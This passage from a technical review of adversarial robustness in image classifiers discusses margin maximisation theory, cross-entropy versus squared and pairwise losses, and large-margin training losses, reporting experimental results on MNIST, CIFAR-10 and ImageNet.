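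2. A smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the normalised margin approaches zero.
3. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the normalised margin.

With an exponential loss summed over N training images, the smoothed margin is ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖₂^D. The loss lies between exp(−q) and N exp(−q), where q is the smallest logit margin, so ln(1/loss) differs from q by at most ln N. Dividing by ‖θ‖₂^D makes this difference negligible as the weights grow. The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it, and shows that the smoothed margin rises whenever the vector turns.

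The first-order conditions in the third result are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖₂ while keeping every logit margin at 1 or more. For a linear classifier, only the optimal solution satisfies them, but a deep network can satisfy them at other points, including some that are not even local optima. The proof for ReLU networks covers only gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

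A Lipschitz bound like that of Tsuzuku and colleagues converts the normalised margin into a minimum distance in pixel space. If β is the L2 Lipschitz constant of the logit margin when the weights are scaled to ‖θ‖₂ = 1, every training image is at least (normalised margin)/β from the boundary. Training that raises the normalised margin improves this guarantee only if β does not rise by as large a factor.

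### Ten thousand epochs on MNIST

To test whether longer training helps, Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of images. The network had no bias terms after the first layer, so it was homogeneous. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin grew very slowly because the gradient shrinks with the loss, so they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was more than six times as large as with the constant rate.

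They measured robustness at five points in the run. The margins below are divided by the product of the layers' weight norms, so rescaling a single layer does not change them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^−10 | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^−15 | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^−20 | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^−120 | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
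| 10,000 | 10^−882 | 0.001180 | 99.1% |

A loss of 10^−882 means that the correct class scores more than 2,000 points above every other class on every training image. Both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic round numbers this small to zero, so Lyu and Li had to rescale the loss to continue training. An ordinary implementation of FGSM would compute a gradient of zero on most of these images and leave them unchanged, so the network would appear perfectly robust on them. Lyu and Li instead used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which works on the logits and searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm.

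L2 robustness did improve. On the training images, robust accuracy at budgets below 0.3 rose at each of the five points. At larger budgets, the final network was clearly more robust than the first, but at some of these budgets it was no better than the networks from the middle of the run. On the test images, all five networks performed almost identically at budgets below 0.2, and robustness improved only at larger budgets. The pattern was the same when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings.

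Robustness improved much less than the normalised margin, which grew about 21-fold between epoch 38 and epoch 10,000. Lyu and Li suggested that β had also changed during training. This mismatch was clearest in the last 9,000 epochs, when the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold but robustness improved little at some budgets. In this experiment, a larger normalised margin on the training set therefore accompanied better robustness on test images, but was a poor predictor of how much robustness improved.

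The average distance can therefore fall over a training run of ordinary length, as Mickisch and colleagues observed. Lyu and Li's theorem applies only after the network classifies every training image correctly. Lyu and Li's networks took about 100 epochs to do so at a constant learning rate, whereas the distances on Fashion-MNIST fell over the first 40. Even afterwards, the theorem concerns only the smallest logit margin in the training set, relative to the size of the weights. The average distance in pixel space can fall while this ratio rises, either because β increases or because most images move closer to the boundary while the one with the smallest margin improves. Measuring the normalised margin and the pixel distances in the same run would show which of these happens.

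### Maximum-margin networks that are fragile

Training longer would not help if gradient descent were approaching a fragile solution. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it does approach one for some datasets, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

One of their examples shows how the two margins can conflict. It has 784 training points in 784 dimensions, with half the points in each class. Each point has the value 28 in its own coordinate and zero in all the others. Two networks, each with one hidden ReLU unit per point, can classify these points. A unit adds to the output if its point is in the positive class and subtracts from it otherwise, and the sign of the output gives the predicted class.

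In the first network, each unit multiplies its coordinate by 1/14 and has a bias of −1. The unit outputs 28/14 − 1 = 1 at its own point and zero at all the others. To change the sign of the output, an attacker must lower the point's own coordinate to 14 or raise another to 14, so the L2 margin is at least 14.

In the second network, each unit multiplies its coordinate by 1/28 and has no bias. Each unit also outputs 1 at its own point and zero at every other point, but at those other points it is exactly at the threshold where it switches on. If an attacker raises the 392 coordinates read by the opposing units by about 0.07 each, all of those units switch on slightly and together cancel the output of 1. This change has an L2 length of about 1.41, a tenth of the first network's margin.

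Both networks have the same logit margins on the training points, but the fragile one needs smaller weights. A unit's incoming weights can shrink while its outgoing weight grows, without changing the output. When this rescaling minimises each network's norm, ‖θ‖₂² is about 1,572 for the robust network and 56 for the fragile one. With two layers, the normalised margin is 1/‖θ‖₂², so the fragile network's margin is about 28 times as large. Almost all of the robust network's norm comes from its biases, which keep each unit switched off near other points.

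This example compares only two networks, but Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers every two-layer ReLU network, of any width, that satisfies the KKT conditions. The theorem assumes that the training points have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly orthogonal. If the largest absolute inner product between two different points is p, the number of points m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

Some network has an L2 margin proportional to √d on such data, and no network can have a margin of larger order because the points are only about √d apart. But if each class makes up at least a fixed share of the points, a perturbation with a length of order √(d/m) makes every KKT network misclassify every training point. When the number of nearly orthogonal points is proportional to d, this length does not grow with the dimension. With roughly √d random points, it grows as the fourth root of d.

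The perturbation subtracts a small multiple of every point in the attacked point's own class and adds the same multiple of every point in the other class. For a point in the positive class, the proof goes as follows:

1. The KKT conditions make each unit's weights a combination of the training points, and force the output at every training point to be exactly 1 or −1.
2. The perturbation does not increase the input to any unit that raises the output.
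3. It increases the inputs to the units that lower the output. The first part of the perturbation brings all of them at least to their thresholds.
4. The rest of the perturbation makes their combined effect stronger by at least 2, so the output falls from 1 to −1 or below.

Each point contributes little, but the many contributions add up. FGSM does the same with small effects from individual pixels. Apart from its sign, the perturbation is the same for every training point and every KKT network, so an attacker who knows the training data can compute it without seeing the network.

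Experiments on random points gave the same result outside the theorem's limits. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on data with dimension d from 100 to 1,000, using as many as d^1.5 training points, until the loss was below 10^−30. At least 92% of the points had logit margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d, applied with the appropriate sign, changed the predicted labels of all these points. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

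### Fragility on new examples

Vardi and colleagues' theorem concerns perturbations of the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new examples. The data consist of k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one label, its centre lies √d from the origin, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. The training set must have at least k(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include some from every cluster, and it may be much larger than d.

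They proved that, with high probability over the choice of training set, every two-layer KKT network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. But if each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes the predicted label of almost all new examples. A network with one unit per cluster would be accurate and would withstand any perturbation shorter than √d/8. With about √d clusters, the perturbation length sufficient to change the KKT networks' predictions grows only as the fourth root of d, while the length the robust network can withstand grows as the square root.

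A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of the k cluster centres, with a minus sign for those in the negative class, divided by d. A typical example has a score of order 1 and the weight vector has length about √(k/d), so a change of order √(d/k) reaches the boundary. Near each example, this classifier is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters, while the robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the example's own cluster because the units for the other clusters are switched off.

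Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters so that any fragility would come from training, since no classifier could be robust if examples of opposite classes were close together. When the clusters are also tight, even a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example has a margin proportional to √d. With only a few clusters, however, the theorem gives no useful bound, because √(d/k) is about as large as √d.

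The two theorems disprove the general claim that gradient descent makes a network robust by maximising its normalised margin. They do not show that margin maximisation makes image classifiers fragile, because photographs do not form nearly orthogonal clusters of this kind and image classifiers have more than two layers.

### A robust case

Training on clustered data does not always produce fragile networks. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on data with orthonormal cluster centres if the hidden units are polynomial ReLUs, which raise the output of a ReLU to a power. These networks withstand perturbations up to a constant size. The cluster centres are √2 apart, so this size is of the same order as the distance between clusters.

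The 784-point example suggests why the type of unit matters. The perturbation of length 1.41 raises the output of each opposing unit to about 1/392, and 392 such outputs add up to 1. If the units squared their outputs, the total would be only 392 × (1/392)², or about 0.003. Squaring leaves an output of 1 unchanged but nearly removes the small ones, so many weak responses can no longer cancel a strong one. This arithmetic shows that a change of activation can greatly weaken the attack that Vardi and colleagues described, though it is not Min and Vidal's proof.

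### A boundary that moves too slowly

Min and Vidal's guarantee is for gradient flow, which has unlimited time. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran studied how long ordinary gradient descent takes to reach a robust solution. They used a network small enough to analyse completely, with a single input x and two ReLU units:

output = ReLU(w_1·x + b_1) − ReLU(w_2·x + b_2).

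The training set has two points, x = −1 with a negative label and x = 1 with a positive one. The best boundary is at 0, where the margin is 1. Gradient flow converges to this boundary once the average exponential loss falls below 0.5. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η of at most 0.5 also converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the learned boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

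The derivation is short once each unit responds to only one of the two points. Unit 1 responds to x = 1, and each step increases both w_1 and b_1 by

(η/2) · exp(−(w_1 + b_1)).

The difference w_1 − b_1 never changes, while the sum w_1 + b_1 grows as ln(ηt). Unit 2 responds to x = −1, and each step lowers w_2 and raises b_2 by equal amounts, so w_2 + b_2 stays fixed while b_2 − w_2 grows as ln(ηt). The boundary is where the outputs of the two units cancel:

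x* = (b_2 − b_1) / (w_1 − w_2).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows as ln(ηt). Squaring the number of steps doubles the logarithm and so roughly halves the error.

Suppose w_1 starts at 3, w_2 at −1 and both biases at 0, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary starts at 0, so the initial margin is the largest possible. Because the two weights differ in size, the units learn at different speeds and the boundary moves away from 0. The margin falls to about 0.86 after 1,000 steps, recovers to 0.92 after a million, and reaches 0.96 after a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this early loss and slow recovery occur with positive probability when the biases start at zero and the weights come from a standard random initialisation.

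They also ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts. In 2,368 of them, the weights had the right signs and the network learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of these runs, the constant in the numerator was at least 1, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of about 100. Since the denominator grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, this would take on the order of 10^43 steps.

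Slow convergence reduces the margin only slightly in the worked example, where it never falls below about 86% of its best value. Slow convergence therefore explains why gradient descent doesn't reach the optimum, but not why image classifiers have such small margins. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because they can contain small parts that behave in the same way. This is plausible, but they proved the convergence rate only for the two-unit network.

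One faster method for linear classifiers is to scale up the step size as the loss falls, much as Lyu and Li did, which makes the error shrink as 1/t instead of 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot in a nonlinear network and permanently switch off ReLU units. They also point out that results for gradient flow may not apply to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient, because Adam has a different implicit bias. The choice of optimiser could have a large effect on robustness, since changing it in the two-image example changed the L-infinity margin more than fourfold.

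## Differential training and the case against cross-entropy

Changing the loss can also change the boundary that gradient descent approaches. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, attributed small margins partly to cross-entropy. They proved that it can give a linear classifier a much smaller margin than the data allow, and argued that the last layer of a deep network has the same problem. They instead trained a network on pairs of images from opposite classes. It resisted attacks far better than one trained with cross-entropy, but the pairing was not the only difference between the two training methods.

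### How the bias tilts the boundary

Two training points are enough to show the problem. Let u = (21, 10) be in the positive class and v = (19, 10) in the negative class. The points are 2 apart, so the largest possible L2 margin is 1, which the vertical line halfway between them achieves. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches a different line, with a margin of only 0.45.

The updates explain why. Let p_u and p_v be the probabilities that the classifier currently gives to the wrong class at each point. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the weights and the bias by

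Δw = η(p_u·u − p_v·v) and Δb = η(p_u − p_v).

Both points have 10 as their second coordinate, so the second weight changes by ten times as much as the bias. If training starts from zero, w_2 = 10b at every step. The boundary eventually passes through the midpoint (20, 10), which requires 20w_1 + 10w_2 + b = 0. These two equations give a weight vector proportional to (1, −1.98), although the points differ only in their first coordinate. Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle is therefore about 63°, and the margin is cos 63°, or 0.45.

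Moving both points farther from the origin increases the tilt. If their first coordinates are 101 and 99, the largest possible margin is still 1, but the weight vector becomes proportional to (1, −9.90) and the actual margin falls to 0.10.

This is consistent with the theorem that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The theorem treats the bias as one more weight, whose input is always 1, so gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², subject to a score of at least 1 on positive points and at most −1 on negative ones. A hard-margin SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone under the same conditions. In the first example, the vertical line needs a bias of −20, which gives a total of 401, while the tilted line's total is only 4.96. Nar and Sastry (2019) pointed out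 in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* that the margin gradient descent maximises is a distance in this enlarged space, which has one more dimension than the data.

### The poor-margin theorem

The general theorem concerns linearly separable training points that lie in an affine subspace, meaning a flat set such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. For such points there are perpendicular unit vectors r_1, r_2, … and numbers Δ_1, Δ_2, … such that r_k·x = Δ_k for every training point x. Let w·x + B = 0 be the boundary that cross-entropy training approaches, scaled so that the smallest difference in score between a positive and a negative point is 2. If γ is the largest possible L2 margin, the margin of this boundary is at most

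1 / √(1/γ² + B²(Δ_1² + Δ_2² + …)).

In the first example, the only such vector is (0, 1), with Δ = 10 and B = −0.198. The formula gives 0.45, so the bound is exact there.

The proof splits the weight vector into perpendicular parts. The vector's component along each r_k equals B·Δ_k, just as w_2 equals 10b in the example. These components don't help separate the classes, because all the training points have the same value of r_k·x. The rest of the weight vector must separate them alone, so its length is at least 1/γ. Pythagoras's theorem gives the total length, and the margin is at most the inverse of that length.

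A pixel that equals 1 in every training image, for example, ends up with a weight of B, although it carries no information about the class. A linear classifier trained on black digits on white paper would therefore put a weight of B on every pixel of the blank border, and an attacker could exploit all of them. With white digits on a black background, as in MNIST, those pixels are always 0 and would get no weight.

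Nar and colleagues emphasised that a subspace with fewer dimensions has more vectors r_k, and so more terms in the sum. But the sum equals the squared distance from the origin to the subspace. If the subspace passes through the origin, every Δ_k is zero and the bound is γ, however few dimensions the subspace has. For the theorem to guarantee a small margin, the data must be far from the origin as well as low-dimensional.

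Subtracting the average image before training works in the two-point example, because it moves the points to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the best boundary needs no bias. Nar and Sastry objected that it can fail on larger datasets, because only the support vectors, the points nearest the boundary, determine the limit. Suppose the positive class also contains (30, −30) and the negative class also contains (−70, 10). The average of the four points is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The extra points are far from the boundary, so the best margin is still 1 and gradient descent still approaches a margin of 0.45. Centring the support vectors would help, but nobody knows which points they are until training has finished.

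Another correction keeps the cross-entropy loss but gives the bias a constant input of 100 instead of 1. A large bias then needs only a small weight, and training approaches a margin above 0.999 on the same points.

Changing the loss but keeping the ordinary bias does not help here. If the classifier minimises the squared difference between its scores and targets of 1 and −1, gradient descent starting from zero again keeps w_2 = 10b, and fitting both targets gives the same tilted boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (2024) cites a broader result by Wang and colleagues, who proved that the two losses lead to equivalent solutions in certain overparameterised settings. Nar and colleagues conceded that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy.

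### Low-rank features

Nar and colleagues applied the theorem to a deep network by considering the outputs of the penultimate layer, which they called features. The last layer is a linear classifier of these features, so training with cross-entropy could tilt its boundary if the features lay in a low-dimensional subspace away from the origin.

They proved that features can become low-dimensional in a special case where the penultimate layer is linear and its weight matrix starts at zero. Each update changes the matrix only along the direction of the last layer's weight vector, and that direction stays fixed. The features of all images therefore lie on a single line.

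They also trained a four-layer ReLU network with ordinary random starting weights on two classes of CIFAR-10. Its 84 features had rank 2 after gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs during training), the first 20 principal components explained almost all the variance in the features.

Like cross-entropy, weight decay can cause low rank. Nar and Sastry proved that in a deep network without nonlinear units, gradient descent with weight decay leaves every weight matrix with rank 1, whatever differentiable loss it minimises. With cross-entropy, this happens even without weight decay.

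These results do not show that the last layer has a poor margin. In the special case, the features lie on a line through the origin, so every Δ_k is zero and the theorem sets no limit below γ. The ReLU network's rank does not determine how far its features are from the origin. An offset from the origin is plausible because ReLU outputs are never negative, but the argument depends on how large that offset is.

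The argument also depends on whether changing pixels can push the features out of the subspace that the training images occupy. A tilted boundary in feature space helps an attacker only if it can. If the penultimate layer's weight matrix has rank 1, no image can move the features out of that subspace. In an ordinary network, a small change to the image might, but the rank of the training features does not determine whether it can.

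### Training on pairs

Nar and colleagues' remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between points from opposite classes. For a linear classifier with positive points u_i and negative points v_j, it minimises

Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−w·(u_i − v_j))).

Subtracting one point from the other cancels any offset they share, and the formula has no bias. In the two-point example the only difference is (2, 0), so every update is along the first coordinate. After training, the bias that gives the largest margin puts the boundary halfway between the lowest positive score and the highest negative one. Nar and colleagues proved that the weight vector's direction converges to that of the hard-margin SVM in the original space, which gives the full margin of 1 here.

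The number of pairs is a possible drawback. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so two classes give 25 million pairs. But training on a few percent of the pairs was enough to reach a test accuracy comparable to cross-entropy's. Nar and colleagues also proved that if the gap between the classes is at least five times the diameter of either class, one update on one pair separates the whole training set.

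The obvious way to extend differential training to a deep network is to replace each point with its features φ(u_i) or φ(v_j) and train all the layers. Nar and colleagues reported that this did not produce a large margin in pixel space. One reason they gave is that the loss does not keep the Lipschitz constant of φ small, so a large margin in feature space may still be small in pixel space.

They then replaced the logistic loss with a squared one:

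Σ_i Σ_j (w·φ(u_i) − w·φ(v_j) − 1)².

This loss is zero when every positive image scores exactly 1 more than every negative image. Unlike the logistic version, it produced large margins in pixel space. Their partial explanation was that gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with a small Lipschitz constant when it minimises a squared error.

Nar and Sastry later proved a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks trained on single images with the squared loss. Gradient descent with a fixed step size δ can settle at a minimum only if the curvature of the loss there is at most 2/δ. Large weights increase the curvature, so this condition limits the weights and therefore the Lipschitz constant. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, the outputs for the two classes differ by at least G, and the threshold is halfway between them, then the L2 margin is at least G/(2L). A larger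 step size lowers L, which increases the guaranteed margin.

The guarantee requires that, for each hidden unit, the training images that activate it together span the whole input space. Otherwise, the bound becomes infinite. Nar and Sastry argued that deep networks rarely meet this kind of condition, because the signals in their hidden layers become low-dimensional during training.

### Planes against horses

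To test differential training on photographs, Nar and colleagues used only the planes and horses in CIFAR-10. They trained the same four-layer convolutional network twice, once with cross-entropy and once with the squared loss on pairs. Both versions classified every training image correctly. On unaltered test images, accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training, a difference of 20 images out of 2,000.

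The networks differed much more under attack. PGD needed only small perturbations to fool the cross-entropy network on its training images, but large ones to fool the differentially trained network. PGD also failed to fool the differentially trained network on most test images. That network was also much more accurate than the cross-entropy network on test images under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

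Accuracy under PGD attacks was nearly the same on training and test images. Nar and colleagues considered this especially important because robustness often falls on new images. They suggested that differential training might need less data than adversarial training to make a network robust on unseen images.

This is stronger evidence than the theorem alone, because the attacks changed pixels instead of features. But the problem was easy, since the network only had to distinguish planes from one other class, and the full dataset has nine others. The network was also small, and Nar and colleagues used standard implementations of both attacks instead of designing one to target differential training.

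Gradient masking could account for some of the improvement. A poorly chosen loss is a common cause of misleading gradients, but it is less of a concern with two classes. If the network has a single score, every loss that rises as the correct class's lead shrinks has a gradient in the same direction, so the choice among these losses does not change the attack's direction. The score may still curve sharply near the image and cause a gradient attack to get stuck. Testing with many random restarts, perturbations computed on other networks and attacks that do not use gradients would help to rule out masking.

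### Pairing or squaring?

The comparison with cross-entropy changed two properties of the loss. It replaced single images with pairs, and a logistic loss with a squared one. The two papers report results for all four combinations:

| Training examples | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | Small margins | No large margin on test images |
| Pairs from opposite classes | No large margin in pixel space | High accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner |

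The result for the squared loss on single images comes from Nar and Sastry's follow-up, which also trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 planes and horses. On artificial two-dimensional data, by contrast, they found that a two-layer network had a larger margin with the squared loss than with cross-entropy for all six random initialisations. The squared loss alone can therefore enlarge margins on a simple problem, but it did not enlarge them enough on photographs.

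The table suggests that differential training needs both changes. Pairing could remove the offset, and squaring could keep the Lipschitz constant small. This is reasonable, but the entries come from separate experiments, and the paper does not give a measured margin for the failed logistic version. It would be much better to compare the four losses by training one architecture with each, from several random starts, and testing every network with AutoAttack.

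Other results suggest that cross-entropy alone is not enough to cause small margins. Mickisch and colleagues obtained much larger distances to the decision boundary with cross-entropy by training on PGD examples. Adversarial training also increases the margin in the two-point example. If an attacker can move each point by an L2 distance of 0.9 during training, the loss can approach zero only if the boundary is at least 0.9 from both points. Nar and colleagues objected that with cross-entropy the boundary would still lie close to the edge of the region the attacker can reach, so the margin could be well below its best value. They may be right, but the margin in the two-point example still doubles without a change of loss.

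In their follow-up, Nar and Sastry proposed a different remedy based on persistency of excitation. In control theory, an algorithm can learn a system's parameters correctly only if the signals reaching them keep varying enough. With cross-entropy, the support vectors dominate these signals late in training. To keep the signals varied, they used the squared loss on single images and perturbed the input to every layer. For each image, they computed one set of perturbations to maximize the output and another to minimize it, and trained the network to give the correct output for both.

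They limited the perturbations at every layer to an L-infinity norm of 0.005, 0.010 or 0.020. With the largest limit, the network could not fit all its training images but had the largest margins on test images. Perturbing only the image, with a limit of 0.020, enlarged the training margins without a matching improvement on test images. Perturbing every layer enlarged the test margins without pairs, so pairing is not necessary for larger margins when training includes perturbations.

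### Squared losses under stronger attacks

Tests of related losses show that measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. Pang and colleagues proposed one such loss in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). It gives each class a fixed centre in feature space and penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The network predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the image's features.

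*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an independent test of this defence on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. A standard attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 24%. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which made the loss hard for the attacker to optimise. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy to 18%. The testers then attacked the distances directly by moving the features towards the centre of each class in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, which showed that nearly all the apparent robustness had come from attacking an unsuitable loss function.

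*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares cross-entropy directly with the squared loss on single images. It begins with a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer, in a regime where training barely changes the weights. If the two classes are separated by a gap, then with high probability the squared loss keeps the decision boundary at least a fixed positive distance from both. The theorem does not give the size of this distance and has no counterpart for cross-entropy, so it provides no basis for ranking the two losses.

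For their experiments on photographs, they represented each class by a target vector and placed the targets equally far apart on a sphere. The table gives their results for ordinary training, averaged over five runs. Both attacks used an L-infinity budget of 2/255, and PGD took 100 steps. WRN-16-10 is a wide ResNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Images and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
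|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15% | 8.81% | 2.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Squared | 95.04% | 30.53% | 4.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.94% | 1.04% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | Squared | 95.02% | 37.47% | 5.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82% | 2.31% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Squared | 78.91% | 13.76% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.89% | 0.83% | 0.42% |
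| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | Squared | 79.65% | 6.48% | 2.73% |

Under PGD, the squared loss seems to make ResNet-18 far more robust on CIFAR-10, with an advantage of almost 22 points, but under AutoAttack the advantage is 1.4 points. For the wide network, it shrinks from 36 points to 5. At a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of every network to 0.16% or less. Changing the loss moves some images more than 2/255 from the decision boundary, but nearly all margins remain small.

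Hu and colleagues explained one way an attack on a squared-loss network can fail. If the network's output for an image equals the target vector for its class, an attacker can raise the squared loss by doubling the output, but this only makes the network more confident in the same class. They therefore tried attacks that changed the angle between the output and the target, or that raised a cross-entropy loss computed from the outputs. The PGD column already uses the cross-entropy version, so even this adjustment left a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

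These findings make differential training's PGD results less convincing, because the same kind of attack greatly overestimated the robustness of other networks trained with squared losses. They do not refute the method itself, which trains on pairs of points and was tested by Nar and colleagues on two classes.

The squared loss had a clearer benefit when combined with adversarial training. Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget. Robust accuracy rose from 37.08% with cross-entropy to 40.46% with the squared loss when the training attack took three steps, and from 41.88% to 44.76% when it took seven. Clean accuracy was about the same or slightly higher with the squared loss. However, the squared-loss networks were trained against the attack on angles, so part of the roughly three-point gain may have come from the different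 training examples.

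## Losses that enlarge the margin at the output and hidden layers

Another way to change the loss is to choose the margin that training should reach and penalise every image that falls short of it. The logit margin is the easiest one to use, because a single forward pass gives it. The usual penalty is the hinge loss,

max(0, μ − logit margin),

which is zero once the true class leads every rival by at least μ. Pixel distance does not appear in the formula, so a network can bring this loss to zero without moving its decision boundary.

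The earlier two-pixel classifier gives its image a score of 0.7. Its weights have an L2 norm of 5, so the image is 0.14 from the boundary. If μ is 5, the hinge loss is 4.3. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten raises the score to 7 and lowers the hinge loss to zero. But the norm of the weights also rises to 50, so the distance to the boundary is 7/50, which is still 0.14. In a deep network, multiplying the last layer by ten has the same effect on every image.

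Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages a network from enlarging its logit margin simply by scaling them up. But in a homogeneous network, the smallest weights that reach a fixed logit margin also give the largest normalised margin, and Vardi and colleagues showed that such networks can still be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. To enlarge the margin in pixel space, a loss has to account for how fast the logits change with the pixels.

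### Dividing the lead by the slope

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, divided the true class's lead by its slope. They derived their loss as follows, for an image x of true class y and a rival class i with scores f_y and f_i:

1. The distance from x to the boundary with class i is the size of the smallest change δ that makes the two scores equal. It is intractable for a deep network.
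2. Replace both scores with their linear approximations at x. The scores are then equal when (∇f_y − ∇f_i)·δ = −(f_y − f_i).
3. The boundary is now flat, so the hyperplane formula applies. The signed distance is d_i = (f_y − f_i) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_i‖, using the dual of the norm that measures δ. It is negative if class i is ahead.
4. Choose a target distance γ and penalise the shortfall, max(0, γ − d_i).
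5. Combine the penalties for different rivals by adding them or taking the largest.

DeepFool uses the same estimate of the distance to the boundary for its first step. The loss for a misclassified image is its distance to the boundary plus the target margin γ. The two-pixel image is correctly classified at a distance of 0.14, so with γ = 0.2 its loss is 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.06. Multiplying the weights by ten does not change this loss.

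The same formula works at a hidden layer if the layer's output replaces x and the gradients are taken with respect to that output. Elsayed and colleagues could therefore apply the loss to the pixels, to hidden layers or to every layer.

At hidden layers, however, the scaling problem returns. If an engineer doubles the weights and biases of a ReLU layer and halves the weights of the next layer, the network gives the same scores for every image, but distances measured at the ReLU layer's output are twice as large. A margin target at a hidden layer therefore guarantees a minimum pixel distance to the decision boundary only if something also limits how much the earlier layers stretch distances.

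The pixel version has a different weakness, because it uses the slope only at the image itself. Suppose the true class's lead after a change of size r in the most harmful direction is 1 − r − 20r². The slope at the image is 1, so the estimated distance is 1, but the lead reaches zero at r = 0.2. A second network whose lead is 1 − 4r has an estimated distance of 0.25, which is also its true distance. With γ = 1, the first network has a loss of 0 and the second has a loss of 0.75, although the second is more robust. This loss can therefore favor the kind of curvature that causes gradient masking.

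Differentiating the slope requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues treated the slope, which is the denominator, as a constant in each weight update and recomputed it on the next forward pass. Each update therefore increases the true class's lead, with more weight on images where the slope is small, but does not directly reduce the slope. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the full derivative. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

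They also set the target distance γ very high. On CIFAR-10 it was 5,000 or more, while the average estimated distance of test images was about 100 after margin training and 70 after cross-entropy training. Most images must have been far below the target, so the loss kept pushing nearly all of them toward larger distances. This rewards a larger average distance, which does not necessarily raise robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget.

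### FGSM results for the margin loss

On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues compared cross-entropy and an ordinary hinge loss with six versions of their margin loss, which used the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm and applied margins either at the pixels only or at all layers. They added a small amount of cross-entropy to speed up training. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.4% with both cross-entropy and the margin loss.

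All six versions resisted white-box FGSM and iterated FGSM much better than cross-entropy, and the L-infinity version did best. On adversarial examples generated from a separate cross-entropy network with ε = 0.1, the cross-entropy network under test reached 67% accuracy and the best margin network reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was about 14 points for the L1 version.

On ImageNet, Inception v3 was trained with the L1 version of the margin loss, measuring the margin only against the runner-up class. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 78% with either this loss or cross-entropy. A white-box FGSM step with ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy to 33% with cross-entropy and 44% with the margin loss.

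In all of Elsayed and colleagues' tests, a loss that enlarged margins at all layers gave better results than one that enlarged them only at the pixels. This is surprising, since the attacks act on pixels. The linear approximation used to estimate the distance to the decision boundary may explain it. The scores are linear in the last hidden layer's output, so the estimate is exact at that layer. Each nonlinear layer between a representation and the scores makes the estimate less reliable, and a pixel-only loss uses only the least reliable estimate. Elsayed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

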